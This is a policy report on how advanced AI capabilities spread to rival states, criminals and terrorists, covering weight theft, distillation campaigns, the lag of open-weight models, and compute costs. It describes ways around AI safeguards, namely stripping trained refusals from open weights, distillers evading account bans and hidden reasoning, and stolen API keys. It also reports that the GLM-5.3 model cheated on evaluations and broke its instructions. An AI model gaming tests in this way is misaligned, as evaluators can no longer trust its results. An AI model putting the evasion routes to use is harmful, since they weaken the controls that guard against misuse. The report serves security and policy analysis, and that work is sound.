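# The Spread of Advanced AI to Rival States, Terrorists and Careless Developers, and the Limits of National Oversight

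## What does it mean for advanced AI to spread, and to whom?

AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to people, groups or governments that did not have it before, whether they build it, copy it, steal it or rent it. The term comes from nuclear proliferation, and the basic worry is the same. As more actors gain a dangerous capability, it becomes more likely that one of them will use it to cause harm or handle it badly.

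Much of the public argument about AI concerns the narrower question of what companies may release at home. A legislature can order a firm within its jurisdiction to test a model, report accidents or delay a release, and can fine it for refusing. It has no comparable power over a foreign defence ministry, a gang that extorts money from hospitals, or a company abroad that posts its model online for anyone to download. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese members of a long-running security dialogue, Chan calls one result "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restricted system in either country and use it. How much a domestic rule achieves depends a good deal on who the likely attackers are and whose systems they would use.

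### What a model is and who holds it

This report concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer. Each model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer trains a model by passing very large amounts of data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strengths of these connections. Running the model means passing a new request through the weights to get an answer.

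Training and running an AI model both take compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Training a leading model takes vastly more compute than answering a single request. That gap has narrowed a little because developers now get more of their improvements by using extra compute when a model runs. As a result, someone with a copy of a model but few chips may get noticeably less out of it than its developer does.

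A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses nearly the same wording, but there is no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists alternatives, some based on dangerous capabilities and others on the amount of compute used in training. Under the relative definition, the difficulty of a given task, such as breaking into a particular power station's computers, does not rise as the frontier advances. A developer can therefore stay behind the frontier for years and still acquire, somewhat late, each ability that caused alarm in the leader's model. The delay between a leading model's release and a follower's release of a comparable one is usually called the capability lag.

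Who holds a model's weights matters as much as how good the model is. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model by sending requests to the developer's service. This lets the developer apply safeguards that stop or deter misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. People often loosely call these models "open source", although developers usually don't release the training data.

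Intermediate arrangements exist, such as downloads for approved users only, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the important boundary at the public release of weights. After that, the developer can no longer monitor use, update the filters or withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself, so the point does not come only from competitors of open-model developers.

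### Building, obtaining and using

Arguments about proliferation often go wrong because they conflate building a frontier model, obtaining one that somebody else built, and using one to achieve a result.

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in compute, data and scarce specialists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that a stolen training recipe is worth little to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, though the thief might sell it to someone who has them. They also report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. So a capability that only the largest companies can build this year may later come within reach of smaller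 but still large ones.

Obtaining a capability from an existing model avoids most of that expense. An actor can download open weights, steal closed ones, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Weights are valuable because they are the product of all the chips, data and technique used to train them. According to RAND, anyone who has the weights needs only enough compute and the model's architecture (the layout of the network) to run the model, and the structure of the weights may reveal that architecture. The cheapest way to obtain a capability is to open an account with the developer's service. The account-holder gets answers but not the weights, and the developer can monitor the account and close it.

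Using a model takes hardware and skill, and most serious harms also require things no model can supply, such as laboratories, materials, accomplices and time. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much compute and expertise that the danger from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That seems right for now, although anyone can rent chips by the hour, and smaller models need fewer of them. Zhang describes a ladder of skill. At the bottom are people who type requests into an existing service. Above them are those who run a model on their own machines, then those who connect it to other software so that it can work through long tasks, then those who alter the weights directly, for instance to remove the trained refusals. At the top are a few who advance the field.

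Building an AI model, obtaining it and using it are different things. Terrorists don't need to build a frontier model to have one, so the hundreds of millions it costs to build doesn't guarantee that they will never get it. Putting a model's weights online lets people obtain it, but that doesn't mean everyone can use it as a weapon. The important question for any particular actor is uplift, which is how much more that actor can achieve with the model than with the other tools it already has, such as a search engine, a textbook or a hired expert.

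### The actors

Six kinds of actor recur in the debate. Rival governments and the hackers who work for them are state actors. Criminals, terrorist groups and lone attackers are non-state actors, meaning they act without a government's authority. The sixth kind is careless developers, who have no hostile aim but take precautions that are too weak for the systems they build or release.

| Actor | Intent | Money | Skill | Access to compute | Sensitivity to deterrence |
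|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival governments | Military, economic or political advantage | Up to about $1 billion for one top-priority operation | Highest; up to 1,000 specialists on one operation | Large data centres, though perhaps short of the best chips | High for open attack, lower for spying and deniable acts |
| State-backed hackers | Espionage, theft or sabotage for a sponsor | About $10 million for one operation | High; about 100 people from several professions | The sponsor's, or rented | Low for individuals; pressure has to go through the sponsor |
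| Criminals | Profit | From about $10,000 for a lone professional to $1 million or more for a leading gang | Good with computers, patchy elsewhere | Rented or hijacked | Moderate; depends on the odds of arrest |
| Terrorist groups | Political or religious violence | Usually under $50,000 a plot, very rarely tens of millions | Varies widely | Ordinary computers, some rented capacity | Low, unless the group has territory or a sponsor to lose |
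| Lone attackers | Ideology or grievance | Often under $1,000 | Usually limited, occasionally expert | A personal computer or a subscription | Very low if the attacker expects to die or be caught |
| Careless developers | None hostile | Little, to adapt an open model; hundreds of millions, to train a leading one | High in AI, often lower in security | From a few rented chips to the largest clusters | High where courts and regulators can reach them |

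The table's sums for governments, hackers and criminals follow a five-level scale that RAND devised for attempts to steal model weights and that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse. The scale runs from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a leading state with $1 billion and several years. Each budget covers a single break-in, so a government can spend more on AI altogether than the table shows, and the most capable states can mount a $10 million operation of this type more than 100 times a year. RAND puts disgruntled employees on the same level as major crime syndicates and well-resourced terrorist organisations, because an insider's access makes up for a lack of money.

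Zhang collected the costs of real terrorist attacks, expressed in 2026 dollars. The stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 cost at most $75, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000. Of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Aum shows that a non-state group can have the means of a small state, but its spending was far from typical.

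The last column is best read as a judgement, because nobody has measured it in the same way. Deterrence works by threatening punishment, so it needs an actor who can be found, has something to lose and cares about losing it. Governments that attack openly usually meet all three conditions. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, lists the difficulty of attribution (working out who was behind an attack) among the things that make AI misuse dangerous. If that difficulty grows, even actors who fear retaliation have less reason to hold back.

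Qi also warns against a neat division between states and everyone else, since models, cloud services, open-source tools and skilled people pass from one side to the other. A single label can also hide important differences between actors. Zhang describes two attackers whom a careless analyst might both call "moderately capable". One is a radicalised microbiologist working alone for months, with a university laboratory and almost no money. The other is a group of five criminals with good technical skills and perhaps several hundred thousand dollars, who want a payoff within the week and know little about their target. The same model would give the two quite different uplift, because the microbiologist already has the expertise and might want help with planning, while the criminals would want the knowledge they lack.

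### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A common way to put these pieces together comes from national security analysis, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies it to AI:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

AI can affect threat, vulnerability and consequence all at once. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they can exploit, in institutions as well as in machines. Consequence is the harm that follows when they succeed.

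In an invented example, a regional electricity company faces attacks. Threat is the number of serious attempts in a year, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the average loss from a successful attack, here $20 million. An attacker's skill must then be counted under vulnerability, although the Federation's definition places capability under threat.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss |
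|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 5% | $4 million |
| New actors obtain existing tools | 8 | 5% | $8 million |
| Existing actors obtain a better tool | 4 | 15% | $12 million |
| New actors and a better tool | 8 | 15% | $24 million |

New actors alone add $4 million, and the better tool alone adds $8 million. Together they add $20 million, because the factors multiply. Spreading mediocre tools to many people, or excellent tools to a few, can therefore be tolerable even when spreading excellent tools to many people is not.

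The same arithmetic can roughly show what a domestic rule can do. Suppose that in the worst case, with eight attempts and an expected loss of $24 million, the rule stops every attempt that relies on domestic companies' services. If two of the eight rely on them, the expected loss falls to $18 million. If seven do, it falls to $3 million. Much of the dispute over strict domestic rules is about how large that share is and whether attackers who lose access to one system move to another. Defenders can reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds. If the electricity company gets the better tool early enough to repair its weaknesses, and that chance drops back to 5%, the expected loss is $8 million even with all eight attempts. Giving selected defenders a model before the public, so that they can make such repairs, is called defender-first access.

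The formula does not fit careless developers well, because they are not attempting an attack. They mostly change the formula's numbers for other people, by handing attackers a tool or by leaving a flaw in software that many others rely on. Accidents that involve no attacker need a separate count of failures instead of attempts.

The formula has two weaknesses even where it fits. Its factors are not independent, because attackers choose their targets and a higher chance of success tends to draw more attempts. Its result is also an average, which can hide the risk of a rare disaster. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $24 billion has the same expected cost as the worst row of the table, but few governments would treat the two as equal.

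### Why AI is unlike fissile material

The best-known effort to stop a dangerous technology from spreading concerned nuclear weapons, but advanced AI differs from them in several ways. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and a state that gives some away has less left. An AI model's weights can be copied repeatedly without losing the original. There is also little civilian demand for weapons-grade plutonium, while the model that helps an attacker find a flaw in a program is often the same one that helps an engineer fix it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* adds that nuclear technology began inside governments, whereas private firms are central to AI and a far wider set of actors is involved.

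Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the same collection as Chan, expects AI to be harder to regulate because computers lack the large, distinctive installations that inspectors can look for. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, goes further and describes AI as neither a high-threshold nor a centralised technology. This is true of obtaining and using models, but much less true of building frontier models, which still takes enormous numbers of chips in large data centres. Zheng also notes that most frontier models and computing infrastructure are in the United States and China.

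## How do capabilities leave the laboratories that build them?

An actor that cannot build a frontier model has to get one, or something that helps to make one, from a company that can. Some developers publish their models' weights. Capabilities also get out when thieves copy a closed model's weights, competitors train on its outputs, spies take the training methods, or employees change jobs. Researchers publish some of what they learn, and outsiders work out some of it for themselves.

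### Theft of the weights

To steal a closed model, an attacker has to copy the file that holds its weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes copying it difficult but possible. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. A thief who gets the file avoids the cost of training and, like anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can run the model outside the developer's control.

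The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. At one gigabit per second, three terabytes take a little under seven hours to transfer. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the transfer takes about four weeks, and somebody is more likely to notice. Developers can also keep fewer copies, give fewer people access and vet those people. But weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, although the speaker expects laboratories to confine them increasingly to data centres.

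RAND's 2024 report on model weights remains the usual reference for how strong these defences need to be. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory should withstand: at SL1, amateurs; at SL2, professional criminals looking for easy targets; at SL3, crime syndicates and malicious insiders; at SL4, routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies; and at SL5, an operation to which one of those states gives top priority.

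Nobody outside the leading laboratories can say with confidence which of RAND's security levels they have reached. The speaker in *Security* says that no public source states it, and offers only her own estimate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to turn RAND's top level into requirements for data centres, is at its first revision. It defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation by a leading state, which falls short of a guarantee. Toner told senators in April 2026 that RAND had found many improvements that companies could make at once, and others that would take years of investment. It would be rash to assume that any laboratory can now protect its weights from a leading state determined to steal them.

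Stealing a model's weights is nearly the same as stealing its capability for a thief who wants answers now, but much less so for a rival who wants to keep up with the developer. The thief also needs chips to run the model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a three-terabyte model would need 38 of them just to hold its weights. Engineers can compress the weights to fit on fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality, and the thief can rent chips instead of buying them. Serving an army or a national industry would take far more chips.

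The stolen copy also stays as it was when it was taken, while the developer keeps improving its own. To improve the copy, the thief needs training data, a large cluster of chips and researchers who understand how the developer built it. A big AI company in a rival country already has all of these and could use the weights to speed up its own work. A criminal gang without them would be left with an ageing model, though it may not need updates if it only wants help with one break-in.

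### Distillation

Distillation lets a competitor take some of a model's abilities without touching the weights. AI companies do it routinely with their own models, to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how outsiders do it to Claude, the company's model. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The distiller gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there go through resellers who run large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests.
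2. The distiller picks an ability, such as writing code, and sends tens of thousands of variations on requests that call for it.
3. It collects the answers, together with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
4. It throws out the bad answers and turns the rest into training examples.
5. It trains its own model (the "student") on the examples. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights so that, given the same request, it becomes more likely to produce the answer that the stronger model (the "teacher") gave.

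The teacher model's reasoning is valuable because it shows the student model how to reach an answer, so developers try to hide it and distillers try to get around the protection. Distillers can also use the teacher to grade answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Claude grade answers against a rubric. These grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

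The number of training examples can be quite small. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate and process them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

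However, the student had to be a capable model already. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale and speeds up or replaces only some stages of training. The distiller still needs a base model, chips and engineers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the same Reuters investigation, also reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but not reproduce everything the leading model does.

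### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. The table combines its February 2026 announcement, a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare described in June, and a September report whose figures appear in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Disclosed | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
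|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Part of a total of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | Hundreds, within the same total | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Part of the same total | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million |
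| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Not stated | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) | September | June to July | 273 in one operation | Over 3.4 million |

The two Alibaba rows cover overlapping periods, so adding them together could count some exchanges twice. A higher count also doesn't always mean more learning, because exchanges vary in length and usefulness. Infobae also reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly sent about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. If the claim is true, some of the ability that customers attributed to Kimi was Claude's.

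All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, and outsiders cannot check most of the records behind them. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and other technical traces, and in some cases from what other companies saw on their own services. It matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

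Two other reports offer some support. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it linked a core group of them to Moonshot. The Stack reports that eight researchers from seven institutions described a way to recover hidden reasoning from closed models, and that their findings implicated models from Moonshot and Z.AI.

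The US government made its own accusations. In an April memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. CyberInsider reports that the agencies described millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024. They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it.

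The accused have said little in public. TechInformed found that none of the three companies named in February had responded by the time it published its report, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argues that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Chinese officials made a similar defence to US officials in July and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times. Beijing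 also accused American companies of training on Chinese material, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Part of this dispute is legal. Distillation is not illegal in itself. Toner says the conduct that the US companies reported breached their terms of service. Whether collecting a competitor's outputs also amounts to taking trade secrets is a harder legal question.

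### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation probably helps the accused developers a good deal, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of their ability. Anthropic says that these developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic also favours export controls, and this claim helps its case because rapid Chinese progress would otherwise look like evidence that the controls have failed. Toner accepts that the campaigns took place but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese developers follow so closely, citing real innovation by Chinese scientists and other forms of theft. Chinese industry sources quoted by Mediafax credit better algorithms and model designs.

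Distilled material may matter even though it is tiny compared with the text used to train frontier models. US agencies speak of billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, while developers train frontier models on trillions of words. But developers can use distilled material late in training to teach particular skills, and at that stage a few thousand good examples may do more than a much larger amount of ordinary text.

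The British and American governments' AI institutes jointly tested how well models turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. The US models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 does much better on general benchmarks. The Decoder's explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so anyone distilling Claude would collect few such answers and the student model would not learn the skill. Anthropic's account of Z.AI fits this explanation. Infobae reports that Z.AI first targeted the hacking abilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, found its defences too strong and turned to an older model.

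The scores would be the same if Moonshot had never distilled anything and had put less effort or compute into hacking skills. A better test would be to cut off the supply of answers and see whether the accused developers slow down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. But IBTimes UK relays a so far unverified report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would mean their supply never stopped.

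A company that sells its model's answers to the public can make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but it cannot end it by itself. Developers can look for coordinated accounts, check who their customers are, hide the model's reasoning and share warnings with each other. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. Each measure has drawbacks, and Toner notes that a filter strict enough to catch most distillers will also block some ordinary customers. Governments can threaten the companies that benefit, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions in July.

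### Methods, people and ideas

Training methods are harder to protect than model weights because they are not contained in a single file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method. They count 44 kinds of attack on these methods and define five levels of protection to match RAND's five classes of attacker.

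Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. At the top two, a laboratory might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, perhaps with government help and years of preparation. Researchers who cannot talk freely to each other probably make slower progress, so the laboratory could lose some of its lead.

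Toner lists three thefts with varied targets. In 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files while he worked at Google, many of them about the company's AI chips. Shortly before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. None of these thefts involved a frontier model's weights. Stolen training data is useful to anyone who trains models, but stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to one of the few factories that can make advanced chips.

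Employees who change jobs carry knowledge with them, usually without breaking any law. The new employer gains practical experience that may never have been written down, including which ideas failed, but it still needs chips to apply it. A developer can pay people to stay and sue those who take documents, but people who leave still remember what they learned. Governments can restrict where their citizens work or which foreigners they admit, but this risks driving away the foreign researchers their own laboratories depend on.

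Published research is available to everyone at once. Google researchers, for example, described the original version of distillation in a 2015 paper. A laboratory can stop publishing, but other people may still make the same discoveries. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A university department can afford eight such chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

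Independent rediscovery is difficult because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important improvements give their full benefit only at large scale. Someone with eight chips may find the right idea without being able to tell it from a dozen wrong ones. Scher, whose team has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, wants governments to restrict some research for this reason. Without such restrictions, secrecy can delay rediscovery but is unlikely to prevent it.

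### What a non-state actor could use

Stealing the weights from a well-defended laboratory takes a state's resources. At a laboratory below SL3, a crime syndicate might manage it, and so might a single employee with the right access, acting out of conviction, for money or under threat. A syndicate could then sell the weights to a government or company with the chips to use them. It could also sell stolen training methods, which it could not use itself.

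Distillation on the scale alleged in 2026 requires a large AI company, but not necessarily a government. A small group could copy the Shanghai method with an open-weight model and a few thousand answers. It would struggle to collect the answers it most wanted, because developers try hardest to block the requests that would produce them.

Most non-state actors find it easier to use somebody else's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably affiliates of an extortion group known as ShinyHunters, who stole the access keys that companies use to connect their software to AI services. The attackers used one key for about three weeks to target other organisations. The key let them use a leading developer's model without an account in their own name, but the developer could still detect the activity and cut it off.

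An open-weight model removes that last control, so a non-state actor can benefit from copying that only a large company could carry out. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets some of the capabilities Moonshot copied. The government testers found that Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks on software without refusing.

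## How long do others take to catch up, and whom does withholding a model delay?

A developer that keeps its weights closed can withhold a capability only until someone else releases a model that has it. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability and roughly four to seven months behind in hacking. Whether this delay does any good depends on who has to wait, because a foreign intelligence service has ways around it that a hospital's IT department lacks.

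### The general lag

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch study found an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

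The lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores have a margin of error, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and treated an open model as level if it won at least 5 percent of the comparisons. If the open model's score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, which beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

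Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor host can make an open model look worse than it is.

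### The lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen needed only a technical background, and eight needed more than ten years' experience in security. The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model was given a way in and had to take over the network by itself in 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

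| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI, June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | At least 7 months |

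AISI sums this up as a lag of four to seven months, which fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model that stalls partway lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

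The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. One network run with Opus costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro, though extra attempts don't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

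A few weeks later, the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, published on 23 July as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), seemed to give a different picture. Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading US models at turning browser flaws into attacks. The Decoder reports that on the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the US models. They also switched off those models' safeguards, so the scores show more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them.

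The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. AISI worked out how long ago closed models had been at the open models' current level, while the joint test measured how much more capable closed models had since become. When frontier models improve suddenly, the gap in capability grows at once, but the lag in months grows only if followers take longer than usual to match the improvement.

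In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest gains it had ever seen, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all released before then, and AISI warned that its GLM-5.2 result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the April gains. CAISI, the American institute, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. For general ability, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another composite index, put GLM-5.2 at 51 points in June, level with a GPT-5.4 released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was at 60 by then.

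Later tests suggest that open models made much of the April jump roughly on schedule. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.AI's competitor Anthropic, describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as able, like Mythos Preview, to build complete attacks on software by itself. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on the browser benchmark used for Kimi K3, and Mythos Preview in 56. Kimi K3 had built none in July.

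Epoch's figure is a little longer than Anthropic's five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's July study, because the tests differ. Evaluators also need to check how a model got its answers on hacking tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that it broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

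### Falling costs and the hardware people need

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published any weights, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor gets a better model for the same money.

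Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the compute it takes halves every eight months, the past rate mentioned earlier. After two years it costs $12.5 million, so many more companies can build it. But a company that still spends $100 million at that point gets a model that would have cost $800 million two years before. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's three-actor example, the largest investor reaches a capability first. A second actor with a moderate budget reaches it later, and by then the largest investor is well ahead again.

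The leader's advantage matters for some purposes and hardly at all for others. If two countries are competing to find flaws in each other's newest software, the one with the better model keeps its advantage. But a model that can break into an old water-pumping station is just as dangerous to that station when better models exist, unless somebody has used a better model to protect it. The leader contributes to safety mainly by meeting new dangers first, so it can warn people or fix things before others catch up.

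An open-weight release shortens the wait for actors with small budgets. They can use a model once a better-funded developer publishes it, rather than waiting until they can afford to train one themselves, but they still need enough hardware to run it.

For the largest open models that means data-centre equipment. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes and need 13 of the 80-gigabyte H100 chips described earlier. Compressed to half a byte each, they fit on one server with eight such chips. A company or a criminal gang could rent that server, though few individuals would own one.

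Smaller models need much less hardware. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). A good gaming computer can run the smaller one. On Epoch's index, the larger model scored 140.8, close to OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025 (141.6) but nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days after the gpt-oss models.

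Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports a broader comparison from August 2025, in which models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, someone limited to a home computer is perhaps a year behind. Speed is also a handicap, since a home computer that processed 500 tokens a second would need more than two days for one of AISI's 100-million-token runs.

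### What open weights give, and what nobody can take back

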